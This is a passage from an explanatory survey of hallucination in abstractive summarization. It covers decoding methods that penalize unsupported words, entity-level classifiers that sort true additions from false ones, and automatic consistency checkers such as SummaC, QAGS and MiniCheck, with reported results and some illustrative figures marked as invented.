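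The journalists, however, had written all of these words, so the figures show that a model is less certain where a journalist started to add something. The claim that the model's own additions start at such points is only an inference. The idea that an uncertain model falls back on common words is also a hypothesis, which van der Poel and colleagues took from work on other language tasks.

Their method scores each candidate word as follows:

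score(y) = log p(y | source, text so far) − λ · log p(y | text so far), if H ≥ τ

Below the threshold τ, the second term drops out and the method works like an ordinary summarizer. The probability without the source comes from a separate language model trained on BBC articles and summaries. When λ is 1, the score is the logarithm of r(y), called *pointwise mutual information*. A smaller λ subtracts less, which is necessary because a word that is extremely unlikely without the source would otherwise score high for that reason alone.

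They set τ to about 3.6 for both models and λ to 0.656 for BART. In the invented example, if the remaining 40% of the probability is spread evenly over a thousand other words, the entropy is about 4.0 and the subtraction applies. "Tokyo" then scores −0.45, "Paris" 0.67 and "France" 0.72, so the summary would continue "born in France". That is closer to the source, but the biography does not give a French birthplace either. The method can favour words related to the source, but it cannot supply a missing fact or end the sentence before the birthplace comes up.

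A similar problem occurs with a real BBC article, which reports that a drunk driver in an Audi killed a man on a motorbike. The weaker of the two models, a Transformer without pre-training, originally wrote that a driver had been jailed for causing a man's death. With the subtraction, it wrote that he had crashed into a car and "killed a couple". The word "couple" occurs in the article, where the driver admits to "a couple of pints", which may be why the score went up.

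The cost in quality was small. Applying the subtraction at every word lowered ROUGE-L by 3.1%, and applying it only above the threshold lowered it by about 1%. For BART there was no visible change. The benefit is less clear, since two automatic measures of support moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Support measure trained for XSum: before → after | Support measure trained on CNN and Daily Mail: before → after |
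|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pre-training | 0.155 → 0.167 | 0.221 → 0.193 |
| BART | 0.126 → 0.128 | 0.232 → 0.227 |

Van der Poel and colleagues trust the measure trained for XSum, which is reasonable because they used XSum data. But they had no people judge the new summaries, and they chose λ and τ using the same 500 references they then used to show that unsupported words lost more probability than supported ones.

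Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, changed the method to subtract each word's probability within the article's subject area, because they suspect that an article's topic leads a model to write whatever is common for that topic. They report more faithful summaries on XSum. Their version fits the election example better, since "2016" is not a common word in general but would be common in stories about that year's mayoral race.

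### People also add what they know

Human summarizers also have prior knowledge, and the BBC journalists drew on theirs more than any of the models Maynez and colleagues tested. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) made a similar comparison with GPT-4. They collected 50 recent sources for each of five kinds of summary, and annotators looked for unsupported sentences in both the human and GPT-4 summaries.

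| Kind of source | Human: unsupported sentences | Human: extrinsic share | GPT-4: unsupported sentences | GPT-4: extrinsic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news article | 13 | 62% | 8 | 50% |
| Several news articles | 62 | 73% | 5 | 40% |
| English news summarized in Chinese | 15 | 33% | 16 | 38% |
| Dialogue | 15 | 53% | 5 | 40% |
| Program code | 46 | 89% | 9 | 33% |

Pu and colleagues report average extrinsic shares of 62% for human writers and 40% for GPT-4. These averages understate the difference because they weight each kind of source equally. The percentages imply about 107 extrinsic sentences from the human writers and 17 from GPT-4, a sixfold difference. About 80% of the human writers' extrinsic sentences are in summaries of code or of several news articles.

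This does not mean that people are less careful. Someone describing a program often knows its purpose, and a news editor may have followed the story for weeks. GPT-4 had only the text and an instruction to summarize it. The human writers were probably also free to use outside knowledge. Pu and colleagues did not check how many of the additions were true.

### When the source and prior knowledge disagree

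Newer experiments give a model text that contradicts what it has learned, usually testing it with questions instead of summaries. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models a false statement, such as "the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball", and recorded whether their answers followed it. They used either a single sentence or a short passage with supporting detail about his basketball career. They also compared each model before and after *instruction tuning*, the stage in which developers train a pre-trained model on requests and good answers to them.

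| Model | One false sentence: before → after tuning | Coherent false passage: before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models much more likely to fall back on what they had learned, but only when the false claim came without support. Rejecting an unsupported false claim may make a model a better assistant, but a summarizer should report what its source contains. A source document usually resembles the coherent passage, which the models nearly always followed, more than it resembles an unsupported claim. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) similarly reports that four of five models followed a single supplied text in at least 94% of cases.

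These results suggest that contradicting a clear statement in the source is not the main danger in a current model's summary. Additions are more likely where the source lacks information, which experiments built on contradictions do not test. The altered biographies fall in between, because they state the nationality but not the birthplace. *MemoReason* (2026) similarly replaces familiar people, places and dates in documents with fictitious ones, but it tests reasoning about the documents, not how often a current summarizer would give Tokyo as Naoki Tsukahara's birthplace.

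Pandere and colleagues also studied the models' *attention heads*, components that carry information from one word to another. Earlier research had found that a few heads promote answers from the prompt, while others promote stored facts. When the five heads in Gemma that most promoted the prompt were suppressed, the untuned model followed the false sentence 83 percentage points less often. Suppressing five random heads in the later layers made almost no difference. This is good evidence that these heads help determine whether the model follows the prompt or its stored facts, at least in small models and for one-word answers.

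### What later training changes

Instruction tuning can make a model rely more on prior knowledge. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few requests in three common training sets depend on a supplied text, so a model may learn to give such texts less weight. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) makes a similar argument and proposes placing relevant text before the answers during training. This explanation is plausible, but tuning does not affect every model this way. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), most models followed a contradictory prompt less after tuning, while the tuned Qwen3-8B followed it 18.1% more.

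Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations, split each summary into single facts, and used another language model to check whether the conversation supported them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, covered 71.7% of the key facts, compared with 60.1% for the related DeepSeek-V3, but slightly more of what it wrote was unsupported (4.3% against 3.8%). For Qwen3-235B, the unsupported share was 6.1% with reasoning and 4.7% without. GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way, were nearly equal.

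Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, got a more favourable result for GPT-5, which scored higher than GPT-4.1 on two automatic measures of consistency with the source over eight datasets. But prompting GPT-4.1 to reason explicitly, for example by criticizing and revising its own drafts, often made its summaries less consistent, and giving a reasoning model a larger budget for intermediate steps could do the same. Yuan and Zhang think that extra reasoning encourages over-elaboration. That would fit the idea that each further step is another chance to fill a gap, but neither study separates additions from misstatements, and related models such as R1 and V3 differ in more than whether they reason. So far, reasoning training seems to have a small effect on how well the source supports a summary, and the direction of that effect depends on the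 model and the measure.

Preference training adjusts a model towards the answers that people, or another program, prefer. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) cites evidence that people often overlook whether a text is factual and consistent when they judge which one they prefer. A rater who likes fuller summaries could well reward an addition that reads naturally, especially if they don't check it against the source.

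The result may be different when the preferences target additions directly. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) inserted errors into copies of good summaries, then trained Qwen2.5 models to prefer the originals. This raised the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, from 0.72 to 0.77 on a faithfulness score from 0 to 1, while ordinary training on the good summaries alone raised it only to 0.73. With three or seven billion parameters, preference training did no better than ordinary training, though these models already scored above 0.9.

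For the smallest model, the score depended on the errors inserted into the bad summaries. It was 0.71 when they contained only altered names and other details, 0.77 when they also contained a small amount of material from outside the source, and 0.71 again when they contained a large amount. Lakara and colleagues think that heavily altered summaries differ so much in style from the good ones that the model learns to prefer the good summaries' style rather than their faithfulness. The differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that training against additions works best when the examples are as inconspicuous as the additions models actually make.

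## Sorting true additions from false ones, entity by entity

Filtering the references and subtracting likely words both discourage additions in general, so they remove true details along with false ones. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Meng Cao, Yue Dong and Jackie Cheung of McGill University tried to tell the two apart. In their opening example, a BBC report on Europe's migrant crisis referred to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The report gave neither the title nor the first name, but both were correct, and a reader who doesn't follow European politics needs them.

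### Filling a blank with and without the source

The McGill team judged one *entity* at a time, meaning a name, a place, a date or a number. For example, BART wrote that the actress Keira Knightley had married "in a small ceremony in France", while the article says only that the wedding took place in Mazan, Provence. The check has four steps:

1. A program finds the entity "France" in the summary and replaces it with a blank.
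2. BART, without the article, estimates how probable "France" is in the blank. This is the *prior*.
3. Another copy of BART, which the team had trained to restore missing entities in BBC summaries, makes the same estimate with the article. This is the *posterior*.
4. A classifier takes the two probabilities, plus whether "France" occurs in the article, and finds the 30 most similar entities that people have already labeled. The majority label wins.

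In symbols, with c for the rest of the summary, S for the article and e₁, e₂ and so on for the pieces into which the model splits the entity:

prior = Πₜ P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, c)

posterior = Πₜ P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, c, S)

The article should make a true entity much more probable and a false one only slightly more probable. In a false example from the same data, BART placed the 2014 Sydney siege at "the Waverley cafe", but it happened at the Lindt Cafe. The numbers below are invented to show what the probabilities might be in the two cases.

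| Entity | In the article? | Prior | Posterior | True entities among the 30 nearest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | 0.05 | 0.85 | 27 | True |
| Waverley | No | 0.001 | 0.03 | 6 | False |

The real averages follow this pattern. The mean posterior was 0.763 for entities that the source supported, 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for false ones.

One could also use the probability the summarizer assigns to an entity as it writes, but that mixes uncertainty about which entity fits with uncertainty about what kind of detail comes next. After "have married in", for example, the next words may name a place, a month or a church. Fixing the rest of the sentence leaves only the choice of entity, and the McGill team found that true entities usually scored higher this way.

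### How often the classifier was right

Two of the authors and three graduate students labeled 2,838 entities from 800 BART summaries of BBC articles. They checked each entity against the article and, if the article didn't support it, searched Wikipedia and Google. The articles supported 67.7% of the entities. Another 15.5% were true additions, 14.8% were false additions and 1.9% were intrinsic errors, which the team set aside. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81 on a subset of 800 entities.

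The classifier then labeled each entity true or false. Because about 85% of the entities were true, a program that labeled every entity true would be about 85% accurate. The F1 score in the table averages performance on true and false entities, so a program that ignored the false ones would score much lower.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "true" (calculated from the label shares) | about 85% | about 46 |
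| True if the entity occurs in the source | 81.3% | 74.2 |
| The same, allowing synonyms | 81.3% | 74.8 |
| True if word alignment finds a counterpart in the source | 81.7% | 66.0 |
| False if absent from the source and the prior exceeds the posterior | 84.5% | 57.8 |
| Hallucination detector trained on synthetic errors, then on these labels | 85.8% | 75.1 |
| Prior and posterior classifier | 91.0% | 81.8 |

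The classifier is clearly the best of these, but it is only about six points more accurate than always answering "true". At judging whether the source supports an entity, it scored 92.9%, the same as looking the entity up in the source, so the probabilities help to separate true additions from false ones but don't help to find additions in the first place.

Most of that help comes from the posterior. Removing it lowered F1 from 81.8 to 70.3, while removing the prior lowered F1 by less than two points. So the classifier depends mainly on the probability a model assigns to the entity when given the article, and hardly at all on the comparison that motivated the method.

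The classifier did worse on a harder test that labeled supported entities, true additions and false additions separately. It caught only 56% of the false additions, and 39% of the entities it labeled as true additions were mislabeled. Its scores for whole summaries also correlated only weakly with human ratings of factuality (0.18 and 0.27 on two datasets), although the other automatic measures did worse. The paper's abstract overstates this as a strong correlation.

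### Familiar errors and obscure truths

The posterior measures how well a detail fits according to the model, and a false detail can fit very well. In the altered biography from the previous section, the probability of "Tokyo" fell from 40% without the source to 35% with it (both figures are invented). Someone comparing the two carefully would treat that drop as a warning. But the false additions in the McGill data cluster near zero on both probabilities, so "Tokyo" would have few false neighbours and would probably pass as true.

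The posterior model is also a poor check on this kind of mistake because it is likely to share the summarizer's stereotypes. Both are BART models fine-tuned on BBC summaries.

Conversely, a true but obscure detail, such as the first name of a village football coach, could get a low score. The McGill team trained another posterior model on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and found that many true additions were probable under the BBC-trained model but very improbable under this one. For the additions with the largest gap, they looked up the ten most similar training examples in each collection. The entity appeared 2.19 times on average in the BBC examples and 0.77 times in the CNN and Daily Mail examples. A high posterior therefore often means that similar stories were in the training data.

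The labels hide some of this weakness. Annotators labeled an entity false if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it. Some of the "false" additions must therefore be obscure truths, and the classifier is scored as correct for rejecting them.

Because the BBC articles end in 2017, the classifier could accept false additions about later events and reject true ones. Juncker left office in 2019, but a model trained on those articles would probably still rate "European Commission President" a good fit for his name and a worse fit for his successor's. "2016" in the London election story would very likely pass, because the year is common in such stories. It might also pass in a story about the next election, where it would be wrong. The classifier could not assess "their son", because "son" is not a named entity.

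The team also used the classifier to train a summarizer, with a penalty for entities in the reference summaries that the classifier judged false. The share of entities the classifier judged true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.1 to 44.6. However, because the same classifier was used in training and evaluation, this result would not reveal its systematic errors. A separate measure of support from the source also improved, from 34.6 to 37.3. This is better evidence, but it gives little information about whether the remaining additions were true.

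### Absent from the source but still inferable

Studies get very different answers when they count how many of a summary's entities occur in the source. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) linked each mention to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and looked for the same entry in the source. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) compared the names and quantities in a summary with those in its source.

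| Summaries | Entities counted | Share absent from the source |
|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists (Nan and colleagues) | Names, with partial matches accepted | 21% |
| BBC journalists (Dong and colleagues) | Places, by Wikidata entry | 60% |
| BART, BBC articles (*Hallucinated but Factual!*) | All entities | 42% |
| BART, BBC articles (Akani and colleagues) | Names and quantities | 28% |
| BART, CNN and Daily Mail (Akani and colleagues) | Names and quantities | 0.5% |

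The figures for BBC summaries differ mainly because the studies counted different things and used different rules for matching them. The tiny share for CNN and the Daily Mail fits the earlier finding that those references rarely add names.

These counts don't measure whether a reader could infer the absent entity. Akani and colleagues checked this by hand on CNN and the Daily Mail. They generated 77 summaries of each article with BART and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. From the summaries they kept, they sampled 50 that contained at least one entity with an exact match in the source and at least one without. Three annotators judged 145 entities of each kind. They could infer 29% of the entities that were truly absent from the source, and the other 71% counted as hallucinations.

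The published percentages imply that 86 of the 145 entities without an exact match were in the source in another form, such as a date written differently. The other 59 were absent, and the annotators could infer 17 of them. With so small a sample, the actual share of absent entities that can be inferred could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 41%. The remaining 42 entities (71%) were not necessarily false, because Akani and colleagues also counted an entity as hallucinated if confirming it would take outside knowledge. Their result is therefore compatible with the McGill finding that about half of the additions to BBC summaries were true.

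A source can imply an entity without stating it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, built a program that takes entities with no match in the source, tries replacing them with others of the same type from the source, and keeps whichever version a trained model scores highest. One summary reported that "three fugitives" had been arrested. The article never uses the word "three", but a reader can work out the number from the events described. The program replaced the correct "three" with "two", which made the statement false.

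In another case, a summary reported that the former German chancellor Helmut Kohl had died at 87. The age was correct but did not appear in the article, and the program changed it to 39. Overall, the corrections did more good than harm. Among 95 changed summaries, the share that were faithful rose from 24% to 60%, and the share with an extrinsic hallucination fell from 72% to 9%. But the share with an intrinsic hallucination rose from 2% to 29%, because a wrong replacement taken from the source misrepresents the source.

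### One kind of inference, several labels

*CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) labels true additions separately from false ones. (This is Shuyang Cao, not the McGill author.) Two annotators read 600 summaries by BART and PEGASUS, 300 of BBC articles and 300 of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They marked passages as *intrinsic errors*, *extrinsic errors* or *world knowledge*. Content that the article doesn't cover is world knowledge if Wikipedia confirms it and an extrinsic error if Wikipedia does not.

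The annotators' guidelines use an article about an inquest into the death of Khalil Dale, an aid worker abducted in Quetta. According to the summary, the inquest heard that Islamist militants in Pakistan had unlawfully killed a British aid worker. "Pakistan" is world knowledge, since Quetta is a Pakistani city. "Islamist militants" is an extrinsic error, because neither the article nor Wikipedia supports it.

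Extrinsic errors were most common on BBC articles, appearing in 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's. Annotators agreed much less than in the McGill study, with a kappa of 0.35 for BBC articles and 0.45 for the others. Some of the gap probably arose because they had to mark boundaries themselves, while a program had already picked out the entities for the McGill annotators.

Cao and Wang also found that the summarizer usually gave higher probabilities to world knowledge than to extrinsic errors. In a summary about the footballer Wayne Rooney's testimonial match, BART gave the correct first name "Wayne" a probability of 0.92 but gave the first part of "Manchester City", the wrong opponent, only 0.10. They trained a new model using summaries with such low-probability names and numbers as bad examples. On BBC articles, judges found the new model's summaries more factually consistent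 than the original model's in 31% of comparisons and less consistent in 7%. The new summaries also contained somewhat less world knowledge, so even this selective method can lose some true additions.

Taken together, these studies label the same step, from a place to the larger area that contains it, in at least three ways.

| Source mentions | Summary adds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mazan, Provence | France | Factual hallucination (*Hallucinated but Factual!*) |
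| Quetta | Pakistan | World knowledge (Cao and Wang) |
| New York | USA | Inferable, so not a hallucination (Akani and colleagues) |

Everyone here agrees that the additions are true, but not on how much geography to count as part of understanding the text. A hallucination rate will depend partly on that choice. Perhaps more readers know where New York is than where Quetta is, but that describes the readers rather than the summaries.

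### Looking the addition up

The classifier's weakness is that it relies on a model's estimate of what is likely. Dong and colleagues (Yue Dong also worked on the McGill study) instead used Wikidata, a database of facts. Their first example is a BBC report of a fire at Plasgran, a company in the village of Wimblington. A summarizer had placed the fire at a recycling centre in Oxfordshire. Wikidata lists Wimblington's county as Cambridgeshire and Plasgran's industry as plastic recycling, so the corrected summary has "a plastic recycling centre in Cambridgeshire".

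Many of the journalists' additions have a connection like this. Only 40% of the places in the BBC reference summaries occur in the source, but 60% are either in the source or one Wikidata fact away from something in it. Allowing chains of two facts added only 0.4 percentage points and increased the average number of facts to search per article from 790 to 5,365. The other 40% of the places were still not connected to the source.

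To correct a summary, their system blanks out its entities and has another model fill the blanks. This model can read the article and also retrieve facts from a large stored collection. Dong and colleagues scored the result by how often the entities matched those in the journalist's summary, looking separately at entities absent from the source:

| Type of entity absent from the source | Match before correction | Match after correction |
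|---|---|---|
| Places | 68.7% | 73.4% |
| People | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| Organizations | 66.8% | 50.1% |

Correction helped with places but did harm with people and organizations. A village has one county, which rarely changes, but a person is connected to employers, relatives, teams and rivals, and a true connection may be irrelevant to the story. Wikidata is also incomplete, and its entries may be newer than the article. When Dong and colleagues wrote, Wikidata listed Joe Biden as the US president, which would be wrong for the older articles in these datasets.

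Matching the journalist's entity is also an imperfect test, since a different entity may be equally true. Dong and colleagues therefore asked people to compare the original and corrected entities. Annotators preferred the corrected one in 26.7% of cases and the original in 22.3%. Dong and colleagues report this difference as significant, but if the paper's 288 annotations are individual judgments, the split is about 77 to 64, which could easily be chance. In 31.3% of cases, neither entity was factual. The correction looks useful for locations but is far from a general fact-checker.

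### Whether a true addition is an error

Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary. The best reason to accept them is that many people read a summary instead of the source, so it has to make sense on its own. "Mr Juncker" is enough to identify him in the middle of a long report, but not in a single-sentence summary. Insisting on words from the source can also make a summary worse, as when Kohl's true age was replaced with 39.

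Chen and colleagues take the stricter view that a faithful summary contains only what the source entails. Akani and colleagues also count an addition as a hallucination if it depends on more than general understanding, even when an outside source would confirm it. The best reason for strictness is that readers cannot verify an addition from the source, and the summary doesn't show them which words to look up, since "France" and "Waverley" look equally certain. The McGill annotators needed Wikipedia and Google to discover that about half of such additions were false, and a permissive rule leaves that checking to the reader unless someone else does it first.

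The inquest summary ends with "an inquest has heard", so anything added to the sentence is presented as something the inquest heard. If Islamist militants did kill Dale, the added detail would be true, but the sentence could still misreport the inquest. Checking who killed him would not show what the inquest heard about the killers.

A true addition is therefore easiest to defend when it identifies someone or something the source already mentions, as a title or a county does, and the system can show where the addition came from. The knowledge-base method can supply that evidence for many places. The classifier gives only a probability, and it was wrong about 39% of the entities it labeled as true additions. If nobody checks additions before readers see the summary, the strict rule is safer, though it also rules out the kind of harmless detail classed as benign in FaithBench, a later benchmark.

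## Automatic checkers on one added detail: entailment, question answering and model judges

Following the strict rule means comparing every summary with its source, and people are too slow to do that for more than a sample. Researchers have therefore built *checkers*, programs that estimate how well a source supports a summary. Most work in one of four ways: they test entailment between sentences, ask questions about the summary and look for the answers in the source, use a small model trained to check claims, or prompt a general language model to act as a judge.

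The journalist's sentence "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives" is a good test because the source supports everything in it except the year. The source mentions only that the mayor, Boris Johnson, will step down "next year", so a checker that follows the strict rule should flag "2016". The scores below for this sentence are invented to show how each method works.

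### Comparing sentences in pairs

An entailment checker uses a model trained on sentence pairs like those of Bowman and colleagues. Given two texts, the model outputs the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral. The simplest method is to give it the whole source and the whole summary, but because it was trained on single sentences, it can be badly wrong on longer texts. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the source, yet an entailment model given both full texts put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

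They got a better result by splitting both texts into sentences and scoring every pair. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
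| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The checker keeps the highest score in each column and averages the results:

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of summary sentences. The summary scores 0.67 but would score 0.985 without its third sentence. A single outlier can distort a maximum, so Laban and colleagues also built a version with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column.

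The Goldsmith summary has only one sentence, so its score is the highest value in a single column. The checker might score it as follows with and without the year.

| What the source sentence reports | Summary with "2016" | Summary without "2016" |
|---|---|---|
| The MP is "honoured" to have won the vote | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Goldsmith was the favourite for the Tory nomination | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Goldsmith has entered the race for London mayor | 0.25 | 0.45 |
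| Johnson will step down next year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The year lowers the score, as it should. But the version without the year also scores poorly, although the source supports all of it, because no single source sentence gives the candidate, the party and the office together. A low score can therefore mean that the summary adds something or that it combines several source sentences. Laban and colleagues recognized this problem and tried comparing each summary sentence with blocks of two neighbouring source sentences, but accuracy hardly changed (74.7% instead of 74.4%). Such blocks can help only when the relevant sentences are next to each other, and in the Goldsmith article they are paragraphs apart.

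The method has no rule about outside knowledge. Annotators of entailment data may use some common knowledge, so a model trained on their labels may well score "Pakistan" as entailed by a source that mentions only Quetta. But Laban and colleagues count any addition as an inconsistency, even an accurate one, so a low score for "2016" is correct by their standard.

### Asking the source a question

A question-answering checker tests the summary one phrase at a time. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, describe one called QAGS, which works as follows:

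1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. A language model writes questions that have these phrases as answers, and the program keeps the 20 most probable ones after discarding poor ones.
3. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The program measures how many words the two answers share and averages this over all the questions.

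In one example, a summary of a rugby match credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. When the question is who scored it, the model returns "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. The summary also has Ryan Hall sent to "Leeds Rhino" for the first time, but in the article he was sent to the sin-bin. The article doesn't contain an answer to the question about Leeds Rhino, so the model returns "unanswerable".

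The result for the Goldsmith summary depends on which phrase the program picks. The overlap below is the F1 score for shared words, ignoring "the".

| Phrase picked | Question | Possible answer from the source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | When is the London mayoral election? | next year | 0 |
| the 2016 London mayoral election | What will Goldsmith contest? | the London mayoral election | 0.86 |
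| the 2016 London mayoral election | What will Goldsmith contest? | the race for London mayor | 0.25 |

Only the first question isolates the year. In the second row, the year lowers the score only slightly because the other words match. In the third, the score is low mostly because the source uses different words for the election. If the source gave its publication date, a reader could work out that "next year" meant 2016, but QAGS would still score the answer to the first question 0 because it copies answers from the text and does not combine facts to calculate new ones.

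Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, tried several options for each step. Picking short noun phrases gave 77.5% accuracy on their validation data, compared with 66.4% for named entities, which averaged only about three per summary. Noun phrases work better overall, but they make it more likely that a year will be tested only as part of a longer phrase. *QAFactEval* also replaced word counting with a model trained to judge whether two answers match. Such a model should match "the race for London mayor" with "the mayoral election", but it might also accept an answer with the year missing.

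Scoring a question 0 whenever the source does not answer it also improved accuracy. Without this rule, accuracy fell to 72.1%, partly because a model that has to answer may pick the right words from the wrong context. The rule causes false alarms when the model misses an answer that is in the source. For example, one article reports that the band Twisted Sister will play two shows, and the summary says the band will perform two shows. The model marked "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so a correct summary scored 0 on that question. When forced to answer, the model gave "Twisted Sister", which would have scored 0.80.

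The table compares these checkers by *balanced accuracy*. This is the average of the share of supported summaries a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | BBC summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the summary's names in the source | 63.3% | 56.8% |
| Sentence pairs, highest score then average | 58.4% | 72.1% |
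| Sentence pairs with a trained layer | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Question answering (QAFactEval) | 63.1% | 77.8% |
| Question answering and entailment combined | 60.9% | 79.5% |

The first three rows come from Laban and colleagues and the last two from Fabbri and colleagues, who relabeled one of the six datasets, so the averages are not strictly comparable. When Fabbri and colleagues reran the trained version of the sentence-pair checker, it scored 60.9% on the BBC summaries instead of 66.4%, so differences of a few points in that column mean little. All the checkers do poorly on the BBC summaries, which have the most additions, and looking up names does about as well as the other methods.

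### How the scores compared with human labels

Maynez and colleagues had already compared entailment and question answering on their own annotated BBC summaries. Their entailment model scored each summary against the whole article. Their question-answering program generated about three questions for every two summaries and measured how many it answered correctly from the article. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare each measure's ranking of the summaries with the human labels, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

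| Measure | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore (similarity in meaning to the reference) | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment did best by a wide margin, though 0.431 is only a moderate correlation. Question answering did worse than counting words shared with the journalist's sentence, which surprised Maynez and colleagues. They suggest three reasons:

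- The question writer had learned from human text, but here it had to work from model summaries, some of which made little sense.
- A summary with an addition can lead to a question that contains the addition. "Who will contest the 2016 London mayoral election?" would be an example. The article gives the answer "Zac Goldsmith", which matches the summary, and the year is never tested.
- Matching answers are poor evidence of faithfulness in summaries this short and abstractive. One summary had a "Star Wars actor James Davis" locked in a caravan. The question was who said he was locked in a caravan, and the article gave the expected answer, "Davis", which does not show that he was in Star Wars.

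The very low figure probably reflects this program more than the approach, because one or two questions per summary give a very coarse score. Fabbri and colleagues later tested other checkers on the same BBC annotations, using Pearson correlation instead, and the order of the two approaches reversed. QAFactEval reached 0.29 and an older question-answering checker 0.45, while an entailment model applied to sentence pairs reached 0.18.

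Maynez and colleagues also used entailment to choose among the four models' summaries of each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single model, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. They warn that a summarizer can always score well on entailment by copying the article's first sentence.

Facts missing from the BBC articles also contribute to the weak results on BBC summaries. QAGS had a correlation of 0.545 with human judgments on CNN and Daily Mail summaries but only 0.175 on BBC ones. Wang and colleagues had noticed that the missing facts made it hard for both people and QAGS to tell when a model had made an error, so they put the journalist's sentence back at the top of the article before testing the BBC summaries. The restored source contains "2016", so both annotators and checkers should accept that date. Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026),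 in *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, similarly use the headline and full text of Japanese BBC articles as the source, so that missing openings do not inflate the count of hallucinations.

A low score for a whole summary also doesn't show which word is at fault. In *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, Marfurt and Henderson (2022) tested how well checkers mark individual words in 150 sentences about CNN and Daily Mail articles, chosen because they were likely to contain hallucinations. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a checker finds more of the bad words with fewer false alarms. Random marking would score about 0.14. A question-answering checker scored 0.203, an entailment checker that examines grammatical links between words scored 0.199, and a simple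 method that checks whether words also appear in the source scored 0.282. The simple method would catch "2016", but it would also flag every new word in a paraphrase.

### Training a checker on missing evidence

*MiniCheck* (2024) handles conclusions that depend on several source sentences by creating training examples that require combining them. GPT-3.5 first splits a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all of these sentences, and the claim and document form a supported example. To create an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes a new document with one sentence left out, and a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows.

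The missing publication date fits this pattern. If a document reports that an article appeared in 2015 and, elsewhere, that the article places the election "next year", the two facts together support the claim that the election is in 2016. The Goldsmith source lacks the publication date, so a checker that had fully learned this pattern would reject "2016", but accept it if someone restored the date. It would also combine the sentences about the candidate, the party and the office, which a checker limited to sentence pairs cannot do.

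A second method uses documents written by people. GPT-4 summarizes part of a document in one sentence. The program then removes the document's sentences one at a time and relabels the facts in the summary after each removal. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 more from an existing set of difficult entailment pairs, changing both "neutral" and "contradiction" labels to "unsupported". The checker therefore gives a true addition such as "2016" the same label as a false one such as "2017", as the strict rule requires.

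The largest version has 770 million parameters. Its developers report accuracy similar to GPT-4's on a benchmark of ten datasets, at one four-hundredth of the cost. They found that it did not need to split a claim into separate facts before checking it. Skipping that step saves time, but the Goldsmith sentence then gets a single score, which does not identify the year as the added detail.

Outside knowledge could still reach the small model through its training labels. If the program removes the only sentence stating that Paris is in France, the fact no longer follows from the document, but GPT-4 might still label it as supported because it is so familiar. The small model would then learn to accept such facts. It is hard to say how often this happened.

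### Asking a language model to judge

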